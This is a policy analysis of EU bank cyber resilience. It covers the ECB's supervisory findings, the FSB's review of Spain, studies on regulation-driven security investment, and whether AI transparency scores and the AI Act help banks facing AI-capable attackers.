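The November results of the ECB's annual review of the banks it supervises showed cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of them and poor scores for nearly three-quarters, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The scores are more worrying than the 92% because they reflect how serious supervisors thought the problems were, whereas a thorough inspector will find some weakness at almost any large bank. The scores do not show how fast the banks patch their software, and the supervisors probably did most of this work before the action plans arrived.

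These figures are the best evidence against relying on the rules alone. Almost two years after DORA began to apply, most of the euro area's largest banks were still falling short in the area it regulates. However, stricter supervision may have revealed weaknesses that nobody had looked for before, in which case the banks might have improved despite their poor results.

The day before Walker's article, the ECB (2026) announced that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and concentrate on banks' financial and operational resilience. Extra capital would not repair the weaknesses, so the decision does not imply that the ECB took them lightly. Donnery and Quagliariello (2026), in *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, had already named operational resilience as a main aim in January, before Mythos was known outside Anthropic, so the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026)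 extended an existing policy.

The best outside assessment of Spain is the FSB's peer review, for which Spain volunteered. The FSB (2025) found that the authorities had good practices and paid significant attention to cyber resilience, but that further improvement was needed because of growing digitalisation and changing threats. The review dates from 18 November 2025, almost five months before the Mythos announcement, so it cannot show whether Spain was ready for such models.

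Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber-resilience* reports that the FSB wanted Spain to map the threats it faces, make its agencies' practices more consistent, identify which suppliers are critical for the country, and create a single national channel for reporting incidents, which would automatically pass the data to every relevant authority. The FSB also suggested joint drills.

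Two of these measures would help a great deal against a fast attack. With a single reporting channel, a bank would not have to report the same incident to several authorities while its systems were failing. An analysis of suppliers would show which ones could affect many Spanish banks at once if they failed, and DORA already requires banks to keep the contract registers this analysis would need. EU oversight does not cover all of these suppliers, because a supplier can be vital to Spanish banks and still be too small to count as critical for the whole Union.

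### Whether regulation makes banks invest more

Banco de España argued that minimum standards set by supervisors could encourage banks to invest in cyber security, and cited three studies. *Cybersecurity and Financial Stability*, by Anand, Duley and Gai, explains most clearly why banks might otherwise spend too little. In this theoretical model, banks share digital infrastructure, so each benefits when the others spend on protecting it and is tempted to let them pay. Fear of a bank run encourages banks to spend more, because a hacked bank may lose its funding. They still invest less than would be best for them collectively, and regulation can correct this.

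*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, by Ahnert, Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, also uses a theoretical model, in which clients leave security decisions to the financial firms they use. Clients who cannot see how good a firm's security is cannot easily reward the firm for spending more on it, and a minimum standard can partly make up for that.

The third study, *Digitalization in Banking*, by Kokas, Vallascas and Rowe, uses evidence from a cyber security regulation that New York introduced in 2017. The regulation requires financial firms under the state's supervision to run a security programme, put someone in charge of it and test their defences. Evidence from a real rule is a better guide to how banks behave than a model, but this rule applies in New York rather than Spain, and attackers in 2017 did not have tools like Mythos.

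The studies support the Bank's limited claim that standards "could" encourage investment, but they do not show that the extra money makes a bank patch faster. A bank can spend heavily on compliance staff and reports and still take 30 days to install a fix, so supervisors who care about speed should measure patching times directly.

### Transparency and the AI Act

The Bank's complaint that AI developers were disclosing less than before rested on the 17-point fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, to 41%. This comparison is less reliable than the Bank suggested, because the researchers revised the list of 100 indicators for the 2025 edition, adding new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

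A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive, and the average could fall because newcomers scored badly. The researchers concluded that transparency had declined, and they may be right, but the 17-point drop does not isolate that decline. The lower average is more useful than the drop because it shows that the average developer disclosed less than half of what the researchers wanted on a recent and demanding list.

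Better scores would do little to help a bank defend itself. Many of the indicators cover subjects such as training data and computing power, which matter for copyright, competition and the environment but do not help stop an intruder. Test results on cyber skills are more useful, because a bank and its supervisor can use them to decide what to prepare for. Anthropic published many such results for Mythos, so independent testing would have helped the Bank of Spain more than further disclosure by Anthropic.

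Banco de España called transparency a cornerstone of the EU's AI Act and said that delays in implementing it were not helping. The main delay under discussion at the time concerned the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Those rules have little to do with a model that finds software flaws. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed moving their start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

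The rules for general-purpose models such as Claude are more relevant, and that delay did not affect them. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It is less clear how far these duties covered Mythos Preview in May, because they apply to models put on the EU market and Anthropic was limiting access to a small, mostly American group.

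Where the AI Act does apply, much of the documentation it requires goes to regulators or to companies that build products on the model, so a bank that fears an attack by someone else's model would not receive it. To defend itself, the bank needs early news of flaws in the software it runs, but the Act does not require AI developers to provide this.
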